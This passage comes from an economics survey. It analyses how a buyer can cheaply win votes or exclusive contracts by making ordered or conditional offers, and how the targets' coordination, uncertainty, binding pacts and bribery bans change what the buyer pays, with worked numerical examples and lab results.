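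Differences among members affect whom the leader should approach first. Suppose A would lose $10, B $14 and C $20, two votes are needed, and the leader gains $26 and offers promises. If the leader went to A first, A could hold out, because buying B and C instead would cost $34, more than the leader's gain. B could hold out too, since A and C would cost $30. C can't hold out, because the leader could buy A and B for $24. So the leader starts with C, the strongest opponent, and gets that vote for pennies. A then also sells for pennies, because the leader could buy B's vote instead.

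If the leader gained only $22, promises would fail. But if it paid on the spot, it could give A the full $10 and then buy C's vote for pennies, because if C refused, the leader would still be willing to pay B $14 with the $10 already spent. The leader would win for little more than $10, even though the three members lose $44 between them. Garance Genicot and Debraj Ray had earlier found the same pattern of generous offers followed by tiny ones for identical targets.

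Chen and Zápal connect this to studies of American lobbying, which find that lobbyists often meet with legislators who oppose them. Their model offers one explanation, though lobbyists may also meet with opponents simply to persuade them. Their warning against reading a low price as a sign of weak opposition is better supported, since in the $26 example the member who loses most sells first and for almost nothing.

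### Paying extra for the decisive vote

A buyer that must make all its offers at once can get a similar result by paying extra for decisive votes, as the earlier three-target vote showed. Dal Bó illustrates this with three neighbors who jointly own a green area. A developer wants to buy it cheaply and cover it with houses. A majority of the three can approve the sale, which would leave all of them worse off.

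The developer promises each neighbor a penny for a yes vote, plus the neighbor's full loss if that vote decides the result. A neighbor who would lose $14 faces these payoffs:

| One neighbor's vote | Neither of the others votes yes | One of the others votes yes | Both others vote yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | $0.01 | $0.01 | −$13.99 |
| No | $0 | $0 | −$14 |

Yes is better by a penny in every column, so the sale again goes through for three cents.

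The argument holds even if the neighbors can talk to one another. Dal Bó explicitly assumes that voters can communicate and coordinate through non-binding agreements, and excludes only contracts among them.

Suppose all three neighbors agree to vote no. If the other two keep to this, each can vote yes and collect a penny without doing any harm, because one yes vote doesn't pass the proposal. The neighbors might then settle for a smaller agreement, in which A and B vote no and C takes the penny. Under a plain offer of a penny, this agreement was self-enforcing, because a second yes vote would have cost A $14. Under the conditional offer, the developer would owe A $14.01 for that decisive vote, so A would end up a penny ahead and no longer has a reason to keep the agreement.

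If A does switch, B is the only one still voting no. The sale goes through whatever B does, so B votes yes and takes the penny. A's and C's votes are then no longer decisive, and the developer owes them two cents in total instead of $28.02. Anticipating this doesn't help A, because if it expects B and C to vote yes, voting no only loses it a penny. Voting no is never the better choice for A, whatever it expects the others to do.

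The penny matters more than its size suggests. In an earlier version of the paper, Dal Bó first considers an offer that pays only for decisive votes. A lone yes earns nothing under that offer, so no neighbor has a reason to break a unanimous no, and Dal Bó concedes that the result is not coalition-proof. He may be conceding too much, because two neighbors who broke the agreement together would both cast decisive votes and come out slightly ahead. In any case, adding the penny settles the matter by giving each neighbor a reason to break a unanimous no.

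The developer doesn't need to know what each neighbor would lose. If it knows an upper limit, it can promise more than that for a decisive vote, and promising too much costs nothing because the payment never falls due. It also doesn't need to approach everyone. If 101 voters decide by simple majority, it could make the offer to only 52. As Dal Bó points out, the vote could be close, lopsided or unanimous, depending only on how many voters received the offer.

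With exclusive contracts, the promise has to cover more cases, because a customer who signs is worse off even if the rival enters. The seller would have to promise to compensate each signer for its full loss unless enough other customers had signed to keep the rival out without that signer. If everyone signs, and keeping the rival out doesn't require every customer, the seller again owes only pennies.

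### What the buyer must be able to do

Both methods depend on a threat or promise that the buyer never has to carry out, so the targets must believe that it could and would. If exactly 51 out of 100 voters said yes, a buyer using conditional offers would owe them $14 each, or $714 in all. Dal Bó examines a committee of three that ignores promises adding up to more than the buyer's gain. The buyer can still succeed for almost nothing if its gain is larger than the combined loss of some pair of voters, although with unequal voters it may need a more complicated set of public offers. In the example of the neighbors, the buyer's $30 gain is barely enough. For ordered promises, Chen and Zápal find that the buyer also needs enough cash. If its budget is smaller than the losses of the cheapest majority, its threat to buy that majority isn't credible, and the price is no longer low.

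A reputation for wealth and eagerness lowers the price here, whereas a buyer in ordinary bargaining usually does well to hide how much it wants something and how much it can pay. A reputation for keeping promises also helps, and Dal Bó suggests that a large corporation dealing with one legislature after another would have good reason to build one.

Someone also has to observe the answers. Conditional offers require the buyer to know which votes were decisive. Dal Bó shows that if the buyer can pay only for individual yes votes, or only for the final result, making sure of the three neighbors again costs about $28. Secret voting is one way to limit the buyer like this, though secrecy has other effects. With ordered offers, the targets need to know what has already happened, or at least hold the right beliefs about it. Chen and Zápal find that if the buyer uses promises, the cheap outcome is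 still possible when this history is hidden. With payments on the spot, hiding the history can change the outcome, but not always in the members' favor. In the example where the leader gained $22, A could demand $10 because everyone would see that A had refused. If refusals are hidden, there is an equilibrium in which B and C both sell for pennies, each believing that the leader could still turn to A.

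Neither method keeps the price low under unanimity, because every target is then pivotal whatever the others do. The buyer has to compensate all of them, in whatever order it approaches them. In the formula for ordered contracts, the distance from unanimity starts at zero, and repeated multiplication leaves it at zero. But a rule only slightly weaker than unanimity may give little protection, as the example with 97 signatures out of 100 showed.

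The ordered method also requires the buyer to be able to visit the targets separately and make each one a final offer. If the targets could insist on answering together, the buyer would again have to pay $1,316 or give up. Targets that can bargain may do better too. Chen and Zápal cite work by Matias Iaryczower and Santiago Oliveros in which the targets approached last demand part of the buyer's gain, which makes the buyer less willing to spend money on the early ones. Letting the buyer return to targets that have refused has no clear effect. Those targets may ask for more because they expect a second offer, or for less because they are competing with one another.

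The conditional method works without this control over timing, but, as with a plain bribe, the buyer must compensate voters for whatever they lose simply by being seen to vote yes. If each of the three neighbors lost an extra $5 this way, the developer's bill would rise from three cents to about $15. A competing buyer is a more serious obstacle. Dal Bó acknowledges that costless control disappears when a second outsider can make offers, although it can survive if entering the contest costs even a little.

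### Ordered offers in the laboratory

The three-target example takes only a few steps of reasoning, and an even simpler version has been tested in the lab. Boone, Müller and Suetens (2011), in *Naked exclusion in the lab*, had 198 students in Copenhagen play a seller and two customers. The seller needed only one customer's signature to keep out a rival. Keeping the rival out earned the seller 450 points before payments, and each customer lost 335. If the first customer refused, the seller could offer the second slightly more than 335 and still profit. The first customer would then lose 335 anyway, so in theory they should sign for a point or nothing.

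Approaching the customers in order helped the seller. The seller kept the rival out in 81 percent of rounds when the second customer could see what the first had been offered, and in 74 percent when that offer was secret. When the seller made its offers simultaneously, it kept the rival out in 53 percent of rounds with equal offers and 59 percent with unequal ones.

But when sellers succeeded with ordered offers, they still paid about 250 points on average for the signatures, roughly what they paid with simultaneous unequal offers. First customers almost never accepted 35 points or less. Boone and colleagues compare this to the ultimatum game, an experiment in which one person proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts or rejects the split, with rejection leaving both with nothing. People often reject small offers in that game, and proposers learn to make larger ones.

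The data also suggest a less emotional explanation. After a first refusal, the second customer signed only 51 percent of the time when earlier offers were public and 43 percent when they were secret. Some sellers offered too little, and customers turned down more than a quarter of the offers above 335, perhaps because accepting left them only a point or so better off. A first customer who refused therefore had about an even chance of saving 335 points, which was worth about 164 points with public offers and 191 with secret ones. Sellers offered first customers an average of 182 and 186 points respectively, about as much as a purely self-interested customer who knew these odds would have asked for.

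## Genicot and Ray: coordinated targets are paid more and still give way

In the models so far, a target that stays free loses nothing until the buyer reaches its threshold, and then it loses everything at once. Sometimes the harm builds up gradually. For example, if three farmers sell their milk through a cooperative dairy, each departure may raise the cost per farmer for those who remain. Genicot and Ray (2006), in *Contracts and externalities*, study a buyer that offers contracts to targets whose payoff from staying free is higher when more of the others are also free.

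Genicot and Ray assume away coordination failure, so their targets never all accept a tiny payment just because each expects the others to. Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2024), in *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences*, similarly assume that when a vote has several equilibria, committee members play one in which the proposal is least likely to pass.

Genicot and Ray conclude that even targets who can coordinate "cannot resist an invasion by the principal" (the buyer), and so cannot keep their best payoff. They get better terms than uncoordinated targets might, and if the buyer can approach them repeatedly, they may also gain some time.

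### What coordination is worth

An invented example, not from the paper, shows how this works. Three targets, A, B and C, each get $14 a month while all are free. If one signs with the buyer, the other two get $7 each. If two sign, the last free target gets $4. Contracts are permanent. A signed target gets only the monthly payment in its contract, and it is worth $10 a month to the buyer before that payment. Everyone is patient, so a month's delay hardly matters.

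The three targets have a total of $42 a month when they are free. Once all three have signed, they and the buyer have only $30 a month to divide, so the contracts reduce the total by $12.

Targets that decide separately may sign for $4 each. If A expects B and C to sign, refusing would leave it as the only free target, which is worth $4. The buyer then pays $12 in total and keeps $18.

Coordinated targets would refuse those offers together and keep $14 each. To sign all three at once, the buyer has to offer $14 to A, $7 to B and $4 to C, plus a few cents each. A signs because it can't get more than $14 by staying free. B knows that A will sign, so it would get at most $7 by staying free. C knows that both of the others will sign, so it would get at most $4. The three offers total about $25.

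The earlier exclusive contracts fit the same pattern. The payoffs from staying free were $14, $14 and $0, which add up to the guaranteed price of $28.

### Generous offers, then poor ones

In the first of Genicot and Ray's two models, the buyer can approach each target only once. The unique equilibrium has two phases. The buyer first makes simultaneous offers to some of the targets, on good terms that vary by target. It then approaches the rest one at a time and offers them much less, close to the lowest payoff that a free target can have. Genicot and Ray call these phases "temptation" and "exploitation", and Chen and Zápal borrow the names for a similar pattern they found when votes are bought with payments on the spot.

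In the example, the buyer signs A for $14, then B for about $4, and then C for $4. The total is $22, $3 less than when it makes all its offers at once.

A can insist on $14 because its refusal would end the scheme. If A stayed free permanently, the buyer would have to pay B $14 and C $7, a total of $21 for two targets worth $20 together. The buyer would therefore stop, and A would keep getting $14.

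Once A has signed, B is in a weaker position, because if B refuses, the buyer can still sign C for a little over $7 and profit. B would then be the last free target, with $4 a month, so B accepts about $4 when the buyer first approaches. C is then the last free target and signs for $4 too.

B gets slightly more than the minimum because if it refused, it would get one more month at $7 while the buyer turned to C. If a dollar next month is worth 99 cents today, that extra month raises B's price to about $4.03. The more patient B is, the closer its price is to $4.

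The buyer has to approach B and C separately to get this price. If it offered both of them $4 at the same time, they could both refuse and keep $7 each. The buyer would then have to offer one of them $7, so the two would cost $11 instead of $8.

The first phase can include several targets. Suppose there are four, and a free target gets $14 when all four are free, $12 when three are, $9 when two are and $4 when it is the only one. The buyer signs A for $14 and B for $12, since it would have to give up if either refused. It then signs C and D for about $4 each, although they would have had $9 each if both had stayed free. Approaching A and B one after the other wouldn't make them any cheaper, so the buyer does better to sign them together and start earning sooner.

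### Why the last two can't hold out

In the example with three targets, it seems that B and C could still defend themselves after A has signed by promising each other to refuse. Each would then keep $7 a month.

If B keeps this promise, the buyer offers C $7.01. C signs because that is a cent more than the pact could bring it, and B drops to $4. The buyer pays A and C $21.01 for contracts worth $20, a loss of about $1 a month. But it owes A $14 either way and would lose $4 a month if it stopped after A, so the offer to C is worth making. B can work this out in advance, so C's promise gives it little reason to refuse $4. The promise would be worth more if somebody could penalize C for breaking it.

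A pact among all three fails in a similar way, because the buyer can offer A slightly more than $14. The buyer then loses $4 a month on A's contract and makes $6 on each of the other two.

A ends up no worse off than before. Its contract also protects it from whatever happens to B and C afterwards, so once it has signed, it no longer has a stake in their resistance. Legislators who have sold their votes lack this protection. They still suffer if the proposal passes, and their losses depend on whether the others sell too. This is one reason Genicot and Ray's model doesn't translate directly into vote buying, as Chen and Zápal point out.

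It suits exclusive contracts better, since the customer who signs gives up the rival whatever the others do. Louis-Sidois and Musolff take another application, company takeovers, from Genicot and Ray. Shareholders in a takeover fear being left with devalued shares, but Louis-Sidois and Musolff note that Mark Bagnoli and Barton Lipman showed this loss need not occur when the number of shareholders is finite.

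### Strong and weak buyers

The price of $22 depends on how much the buyer stands to gain. The table keeps the targets' payoffs at 14, 7 and 4 and changes only what a signed target is worth to the buyer. It assumes that targets deciding separately expect one another to sign.

| Worth of each signed target to the buyer | Targets decide separately | Coordinated targets, all offers at once | Coordinated targets, offers in the best order |
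|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | $12 | Buyer gives up | Buyer gives up |
| $8 | $12 | Buyer gives up | $22 |
| $10 | $12 | $25 | $22 |
| $11 | $12 | $25 | About $12 |

If the buyer gains $6 a month from each contract, coordination keeps the buyer out. The three contracts would bring in $18 a month, which isn't enough to pay coordinated targets even in the best order. The claim that targets cannot resist holds only if the buyer gains enough from each target, which in this example means more than about $7.33 a month.

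Coordination hardly helps against the buyer in the last row. If A refused, the buyer would be willing to pay B $14 and C $7, because the two are now worth $22. A would then be the last free target, so it signs for about $4, and the generous first phase disappears. An extra dollar of gain per target cuts the buyer's bill by $10.

In this example, coordination stops weak buyers and raises the price for mid-strength buyers, but a strong buyer that can choose the order of its offers pays about what it would have paid without coordination.

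All of this happens without anyone making a mistake about the others. *Contracting with externalities and outside options* (Bloch and Gomes, 2006) helps explain why removing such mistakes is not enough. Bloch and Gomes study players who form coalitions over time while also playing a repeated game, in equilibria where behavior depends only on the current situation and not on how the players got there. Every such equilibrium without coordination failure is efficient, meaning no possible gain is wasted, if nobody's outside option (what a player gets without an agreement) depends on what the others do. When outside options do depend on the others, all of these equilibria may be inefficient. In the example, A's signature costs B and C $7 a month each, and A's contract doesn't make A or the buyer pay for that.

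### When the buyer can come back

Genicot and Ray's second model lets the buyer approach the same target repeatedly, which produces many equilibria instead of one. Their earlier circulated version, *Contracts and Externalities* (2003), reports that the targets can force the buyer to wait in some of these equilibria. But the delay always ends in finite time.

The example suggests how different equilibria can arise. Suppose A has signed for $14 and the buyer offers B $4. If B expects C to accept about $4 at the next visit, B accepts, because refusing would soon leave B as the only target who hasn't signed. C reasons the same way about B, so the buyer signs both for $8.

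The two targets may be more optimistic. Suppose each expects the buyer to return with $7 if it refuses $4. Then neither accepts $4. The buyer would meet the same refusal from either target, so it might as well return with $7 as expected. After one target signs for $7, the other is alone and accepts $4. The buyer now pays the two $11, which brings the total back to $25. Because it can return, the buyer loses the $3 it had saved by making offers in order.

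Such expectations can also make the buyer wait. Suppose everyone expects B and C to hold out for $11 if the buyer approaches anyone before a certain date, but to settle for $8 after it. Moving immediately earns the buyer $5 a month, while waiting will eventually earn it $8 a month. As long as the date isn't too far off, the buyer does better by waiting, and all three targets keep their $14 in the meantime.

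How long it will wait depends on its discount factor, the value today of a dollar due one period later. It will wait up to 46 periods for the better terms if the factor is 0.99, and up to 469 if it is 0.999. This matches Genicot and Ray's finding that the longest possible delay grows without limit as the discount factor approaches one.

Genicot and Ray show that even very patient targets cannot remain free almost permanently. They measure a target's payoff as an average over all periods, weighted toward earlier ones, and find that it always stays below a fully free target's payoff by a gap that does not close as the players become more patient.

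In the example, B gets $14 per period during the delay and $4 per period afterwards. Its average is about $7.70 with a delay of 46 periods and a discount factor of 0.99, and about $7.75 with a delay of 469 periods and a discount factor of 0.999. The average hardly changes, even though the delay is about ten times as long, because a more patient target gives more weight to the periods after the delay ends.

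The size of the gap depends on what the buyer can get by acting at once. The buyer can always offer $14, $7 and $4, which earns it $5 a month. The buyer and the targets together never have more than $42 a month, so the targets together can't average more than $37 a month, however patient everyone is and however the targets hold out.

A higher discount factor may also just mean that offers come more often. If the buyer can return every three days instead of once a month, the same person's discount factor rises from 0.99 to about 0.999. The 469 periods then last just under four years, about as long as the original 46 months.

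The delay is still valuable to the targets. B averages $7.70 with the wait, compared with about $4 if the buyer signs everyone immediately on the cheaper terms, and the $12 monthly loss doesn't occur during the wait. In practice, extra time might also help because the buyer could run out of money or lose interest. But in the model, the targets have no particular way to bring about the delay, which depends on the buyer and all the targets sharing the right expectations. There are also other equilibria with no delay.

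### Does returning help the buyer or the targets?

Segal and Whinston found that a buyer gains from being able to return to targets that have refused, but in Genicot and Ray's model this ability hurts the buyer. Chen and Zápal connect the difference to whether the buyer must eventually stop approaching targets. Of the two opposing effects mentioned earlier, competition among the targets matters more in Segal and Whinston's model, and the hope of a better offer matters more in Genicot and Ray's.

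The example shows both effects. With a single round of visits, A could demand $14 because its refusal would end the scheme. Now suppose the buyer can go around the group exactly twice. If A refuses in the first round, the buyer can still sign one of the others, for $14 if necessary, and then sign the rest cheaply, leaving A with about $4. A therefore signs for about $4 at the first visit, and B and C soon do the same. The extra round lowers the buyer's total payment from $22 to about $12.

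A target can't hope for a better offer after the second round, because no more offers will come. If there is no final round, it can keep hoping for one each time it refuses. The buyer would like to announce that an offer is its last, but the target knows the buyer will still want its signature next month. A real deadline could therefore help the buyer, for example if its funding expired or a rival was due to enter the market by a certain date.

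In Genicot and Ray's models, the buyer makes the offers. Galasso (2008), in *Coordination and bargaining power in contracting with externalities*, builds on their work with a model in which both the buyer and the targets make offers and the targets can coordinate. Bargaining can break the targets' coordination, and the buyer's payoff can fall as its bargaining power rises. A buyer might therefore do better by giving up some of its power to dictate terms, which suggests that targets are not always safer when they gain power.

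## What a buyer must pay to succeed however the targets respond

A buyer that doesn't know how well its targets will coordinate can pay the guaranteed price to remove that risk. The difference between that price and what it would pay if it could count on its favorite equilibrium is a premium for certainty. Seen this way, coordination adds that premium to the buyer's cost. The premium may be most of the total or zero, depending on the targets' payoffs and what they know about one another.

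### When certainty costs extra

The ranked payments in the earlier three-customer example are a case of divide and conquer, which Segal analyzed in 2003. Halac gives the general argument for these rankings. If agreeing becomes more attractive as more targets agree, adding a few cents to each payment in any such ranking makes universal agreement the only equilibrium. No other scheme with the same guarantee costs less than the cheapest ranking.

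A buyer may not have to pay a premium to guarantee success if agreeing becomes less attractive as more targets agree. Suppose a developer is buying plots of land, and the remaining plots become more valuable as their neighbors sell. A price that persuades an owner to sell when everyone else has sold is more than enough when fewer have sold, so the developer pays nothing extra for certainty.

With exclusive contracts, almost the whole price can be a premium for guaranteeing success, as when the buyer pays three customers $28 instead of a few cents. Employers can face a smaller premium of the same kind. Eyal Winter showed in 2004 that an employer who can pay bonuses only if the team succeeds, and who wants to be sure that everyone works, may have to promise identical workers different bonuses.

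*Costless Coordination through Public Contracting* (Yuan 2026) gives an example in which working costs each of two workers 200. Their project succeeds for certain if both work, with probability 1/3 if one does, and with probability 1/9 if neither does. A worker who expects the other to work needs a bonus of 300, because working raises the probability of success by 2/3. A worker who expects the other to shirk needs 900, because working then raises it by only 2/9. An employer using Winter's method promises 900 to one worker and 300 to the other. Guaranteeing that both work therefore takes 1,200 in bonuses, twice the 600 that is enough when each expects the other to work.

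### Whom to compensate

If the targets are identical, their order in the ranking doesn't affect the cost. In *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts*, Chan (2025) works out the best order when they differ. For exclusive contracts, the buyer should put the customers who care least about the outcome at the top. Suppose A would lose $10, B $14 and C $20, and the buyer needs two signatures. It pays A and B in full and gives C nothing, for a total of $24. With B and C at the top, it would pay $34.

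The buyer makes all its offers at once, so a place at the top of this ranking means full compensation, not an earlier offer. Chen and Zápal's leader approached the same three members one at a time, starting with C. In both cases C, who loses most, gets almost nothing.

Chan applies the same reasoning to an employer that pays workers not to join a union. The employer starts with those who would gain least from the union or who earn low wages, even if other workers matter more to the union's strength. The order can change if the buyer can pay only when its project succeeds. In one of Halac's examples, a firm seeks 20 units of capital from one investor and 10 from another, and its chance of success is the share of the 30 units it raises. Both investors could earn a safe 10 percent elsewhere. The firm expects to pay 4 units in returns if it ranks the large investor first, and 5 if it ranks the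 small one first.

Chan's conditions don't cover a plain majority vote. In the three-target vote, voting yes harms a target only if exactly one of the other two votes yes. Agreeing therefore becomes less attractive and then more attractive as support grows, so the amount a buyer must pay to be certain of success needs a separate analysis.

### Small bribes for everyone

Louis-Sidois and Musolff analyze this for voters who don't know exactly how much the others stand to lose. In their opening example, three members vote simultaneously on a proposal that needs two votes. If it passes, each member suffers a loss that only they know, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The buyer publicly promises as many members as it likes the same bribe for voting yes. As before, the members play the equilibrium that is worst for the buyer.

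Bribing two members costs 2. The unbribed member votes no, so if one bribed member votes yes, the other decides the result. A member whose loss is close to 1 will then refuse any bribe much below 1. The buyer can't tell which members have large losses, so it must offer 1 to both.

Now suppose the buyer offers all three members a bribe b. Each votes yes if its loss is below some cutoff v. Because losses are spread evenly from 0 to 1, v is also the probability that a member votes yes. A member is pivotal if exactly one of the other two votes yes, which has probability 2v(1 − v). For a member whose loss is exactly v, the expected cost of voting yes is

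v × 2v(1 − v) = 2v²(1 − v).

That member must be indifferent, so in equilibrium this cost equals the bribe. At a bribe of 1/4, for example, the members can use a cutoff of 1/2, and the proposal fails half the time. The expected cost peaks at 8/27, or about 0.30, when v = 2/3. If the bribe is any higher, no cutoff leaves a member indifferent, and the only equilibrium is for everyone to vote yes. Three bribes of 8/27 total 8/9, less than half the cost of bribing two members. The members lose 1.5 between them on average, so the bribes undercompensate them even though they coordinate on their best equilibrium.

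The members can coordinate, but they never learn one another's losses. If they all knew that each member would lose exactly 1/2, two of them could agree to vote no while the third took the bribe. Neither of the two would break the agreement for less than 1/2, so the buyer would have to pay two members 1/2 each to be certain of success. Adding a small bribe for the third member wouldn't help.

This agreement fails when losses are private. Suppose A takes the bribe, B and C agree to vote no, and the bribe is just over 8/27. B will still vote yes if its loss is below about 0.30. C therefore has only about a 70 percent chance of being pivotal, and will vote yes if its loss is below about 0.42. That makes B less likely to be pivotal, so B will now vote yes if its loss is below about 0.51. The cutoffs keep rising in this way until nobody votes no.

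For larger committees, Louis-Sidois and Musolff find that the buyer should bribe at least about 50 percent more members than it needs, or everyone if the committee is too small for that. The more widely members' losses vary, the more members the buyer should bribe. If losses are spread evenly from 0 to 1, it should always bribe everyone. The 50 percent figure assumes that members who receive the same bribe follow the same rule. Members with nearly identical losses could do better by agreeing on who votes no, so the result is more convincing when losses vary widely.

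The cost also grows more slowly than the committee, because each member of a larger committee is less likely to be pivotal. The table applies Louis-Sidois and Musolff's formulas to a two-thirds rule, with losses spread evenly from 0 to 1.

| Committee | Full price for only the votes needed | Bribing everyone, simultaneous vote | Bribing everyone, roll-call vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 members, 2 votes needed | 2 | 0.89 | 1.50 |
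| 30 members, 20 votes needed | 20 | 3.06 | 2.73 |
| 300 members, 200 votes needed | 200 | 9.76 | 2.97 |

In the roll-call version, the buyer announces all the bribes before voting starts, and members then vote in a known order and see the earlier votes. The early voters take the money and rely on the later ones to stop the proposal. Under a two-thirds rule, the bribes never total more than 3, however large the committee.

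The earlier example of 101 voters shows how little protection coordination may give. Suppose their losses are spread evenly between zero and $28, so the average is still $14, and the proposal needs 51 votes. The buyer can guarantee a win by offering each voter about $1.12, or $113 in total. Voters who treated one another's votes as coin tosses sold their votes for almost the same amount, $1.11 each. Coordinated voters do best by making each vote as likely as possible to be decisive, but with 101 voters that likelihood is at most about 8 percent.

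Exclusive contracts are again far more expensive. By the same method, the buyer would have to pay 101 customers with these losses about $11 each, or about $1,140 in total. That is more than the $1,010 it would gain at $10 per customer.

Equal bribes aren't always the cheapest. Suppose each of three members is equally likely to lose 0 or 1. Equal bribes then cost 1.5 in total, but bribes of 0.51, 0.51 and 0.01 also guarantee success and cost 1.03. Members with nothing to lose always take the money, so no vote is decisive more than half the time. A member's expected loss from voting yes is therefore at most 0.5, and 0.51 is enough to win two of the members. Once those two are certain to vote yes, the third can't affect the result and accepts 0.01.

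The buyer also has to make its offers publicly. If it made them privately, it could save money by bribing only as many members as it needed and telling each that it had bribed more. Members would realize this, and each would demand a bribe that covered the largest possible loss. A unanimity rule also forces the buyer to pay in full, as it does when offers are ordered and conditional.

In an earlier draft, Louis-Sidois and Musolff compare this strategy to jury tampering by the union leader Jimmy Hoffa, whose associates approached many jurors, offered surprisingly little and made no great effort to hide it. The comparison is loose because Hoffa didn't need a majority. A federal conviction requires a unanimous jury, so one juror was enough to prevent it.

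### Equal payments when the stakes are slightly uncertain

A buyer who uses divide and conquer pays identical targets different amounts. Heijmans (2023), in *Unraveling Coordination Problems*, shows that a small amount of uncertainty about payoffs can make these unequal payments unnecessary. Each target has a private, slightly inaccurate estimate of some condition that affects everyone, such as how good a rival's product will be. Targets whose estimates strongly favor signing will sign whatever the others do. Those with slightly less favorable estimates can count on these signatures, so they sign too, and the same reasoning extends to targets with still less favorable estimates. A similar argument works in the opposite direction, starting from the targets that would never sign. The two arguments meet at a single cutoff, which leaves only one equilibrium.

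A target exactly at the cutoff doesn't know whether the others' estimates are higher or lower than its own, so it considers every possible number of other signatures equally likely. The payment must cover its average loss from signing. In the three-customer example, zero, one or two others might sign. Signing is $14 worse than refusing in the first two cases and no worse in the third, so the payment is two-thirds of $14, or about $9.33. Three such payments cost $28, exactly as much as divide and conquer, so the buyer no longer has to discriminate but still pays the same premium. A later version of *Unraveling Coordination Problems* reports that, more generally, when agents are identical, the cost of equal treatment approaches that of the cheapest unequal scheme.

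Chan's analysis helps explain why the totals match. It uses a potential function, which gives every set of choices a score that rises whenever a target benefits from switching. If each customer is offered p, the first and second signatures each change the score by p − 14, and the third changes it by p. The score is therefore higher when everyone signs than when everyone refuses only if the payments total more than $28. In games like this one, slight uncertainty leads players to the outcome with the highest score. Chan proves that divide and conquer is the cheapest approach for any buyer at least as pessimistic as this benchmark, so a buyer can be willing to pay $28 without assuming the worst equilibrium.

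Heijmans's result seems to conflict with Segal and Whinston's finding that coordinated customers defeat every uniform offer the buyer can afford. The buyer gains $10 per customer, so it can afford to offer each one $9.33. But customers who know their payoffs exactly can agree to refuse that offer, and each will keep to the agreement. In Heijmans's model this agreement fails because no customer can be sure what the others' estimates are.

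The result therefore helps a harmful buyer only if four conditions hold. Signing must become more attractive as others sign, which is true of exclusive contracts but not of a majority vote. Everyone must know what the buyer has offered. There must be some circumstances in which a target would sign regardless of what the others do, and some in which it would refuse regardless. Finally, the targets must be unable to pool enough information to remove their doubts about one another, which is hard to ensure in a group that can talk freely and compare evidence.

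Some experimental evidence suggests that equal treatment works better when the principal wants an outcome that is good for the group. In *Comparing Subsidies to Solve Coordination Failure*, Heijmans and Suetens (2025) compared divide-and-conquer subsidies with equally expensive ones that made the efficient equilibrium less risky for everyone. The subsidies that reduced risk for everyone increased coordination more effectively or at lower cost. But when a buyer is harming its targets, the efficient equilibrium may be the one in which they refuse.

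### Can a public message remove the premium?

Yuan goes further and entirely removes the premium an employer must pay. In the two-worker example, one worker first publicly chooses between "collaborate" and "monopolize". Collaborating gives both workers a bonus of 303 if the project succeeds. Monopolizing gives the worker who chose it a bonus of 906 and the other worker nothing.

A worker who monopolizes can expect about 102 after the cost of effort, even though the other worker will shirk. One who chooses to collaborate and then shirks can expect at most 101. Choosing to collaborate is therefore a credible sign that the worker intends to work, and the other worker responds by working too. Each then gets 103, more than from monopolizing. The employer pays 606 in total, and could bring this as close to 600 as it liked. Under Heijmans's method, it would pay each worker a bonus of 450, or 900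 in total.

This reasoning requires more than ordinary equilibrium play, because there is still a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which the worker monopolizes because both would shirk if the worker chose to collaborate. Yuan excludes it by repeatedly eliminating strategies that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. To rule out every subgame-perfect equilibrium, an employer would need something stronger.

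The scheme also requires the workers to prefer the outcome the employer wants. At a bonus of 303, each gets 103 if both work and about 34 if both shirk. Customers offered penny contracts prefer that everyone refuse, which is the outcome the buyer doesn't want. Suppose the buyer let A choose between a fixed sum and going ahead with the contracts. Going ahead would show that A intended to sign only if the sum were more than the zero A gets if everyone refuses and less than the −$13.99 A gets if everyone signs, which is impossible. The buyer could satisfy both conditions by paying more than $14 for each signature, but then customers would sign without any message.

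A buyer can do better with Dal Bó's conditional offers if it can observe signatures and make one target's payment depend on the others' answers. These offers work even though the targets dislike the result. The employer in Yuan's paper can't observe effort, so it has to make bonuses depend on messages instead.

Yuan also points to Winter's result that when workers can coordinate, bonuses slightly above 300 are enough without any messages, because working together is the only coalition-proof equilibrium. Talk among workers can save an employer the premium that talk among customers forces a harmful buyer to pay.

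## Whether targets can bind themselves

Talk alone doesn't stop ordered or conditional offers, but a binding pact might. If the pact makes any target that sells pay a penalty, the buyer must cover that penalty too, however it arranges its offers. The near-zero price therefore depends on whether the targets can set up such a pact and keep it in force while the buyer tries to break it.

### Making a yes vote costly

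Dal Bó also considers what happens if voters, such as the three neighbors who own the green area, can sign a pact before the developer makes its offers. Under this pact, anyone who votes no receives a fixed sum, say $5, from each of the other two. Payments between two no voters cancel out, so only those between a yes voter and a no voter matter. However the others vote, a neighbor who switches from no to yes ends up $10 worse off, before counting any harm from the sale.

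The developer can still promise $14 extra for a decisive vote and never have to pay it. But it must now also pay each of the three neighbors $10 to vote yes, or $30 in total. It could instead pay only two of them for both the penalty and the loss, which would cost $48. In general, if switching to yes costs a neighbor t, the developer pays the smaller of 3t and 2(L + t). Since it gains only $30 from the sale, any t above $10 makes buying the votes unprofitable.

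If all three neighbors vote yes, they pay each other nothing. The developer is paying each neighbor to give up the chance to collect $10 as the only no voter, and the neighbors keep everything it pays. So they can also use the pact to get a good price when a sale is worth making. If the developer stood to gain $60, setting t just under $20 would bring them nearly $60 in return for a loss of $42.

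This works only if the neighbors can tie payments to each person's vote, have the money to pay, and have someone who will reliably collect it. Dal Bó points out that committee members may lack the money and the means of enforcement. He suggests this is partly why legislators have an interest in forming political parties, since a party with internal discipline makes their promises to one another credible. Members also don't need much cash if the party can deny a committee seat or a nomination to anyone who sells their vote.

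Constituents who punish a yes vote also raise its price, and Dal Bó's formula still applies with the punishment in place of t. But this protects the legislators less than a pact would, because the punishment is a real loss rather than a payment to a colleague. If the penalty is $14 each, the buyer pays three legislators $42. That covers their penalties but not the $14 that each loses when the proposal passes. Under the neighbors' pact, the same $42 would cover their whole loss.

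Constituents also have to recognize a bad proposal. If they are misinformed, they may reward the legislators who vote for it. Dal Bó adds that a government can offer conditional payments to whole constituencies, in the form of local public projects. Voters who expect a new project in return for a yes vote have no reason to punish their legislator for it, and the decision can again become nearly free to buy.

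### Banning the sale in advance

Rasmusen and Ramseyer ask why legislators ban bribery and pay police and prosecutors to enforce the ban when they could keep the income from bribes. In their model, legislators who expect to sell their votes for less than they lose by selling them are better off if nobody can buy votes. It is also cheaper for voters to persuade legislators to accept a ban when bribes are small. Rasmusen and Ramseyer predict that bans are more likely in larger legislatures, where members find it harder to coordinate on a good price.

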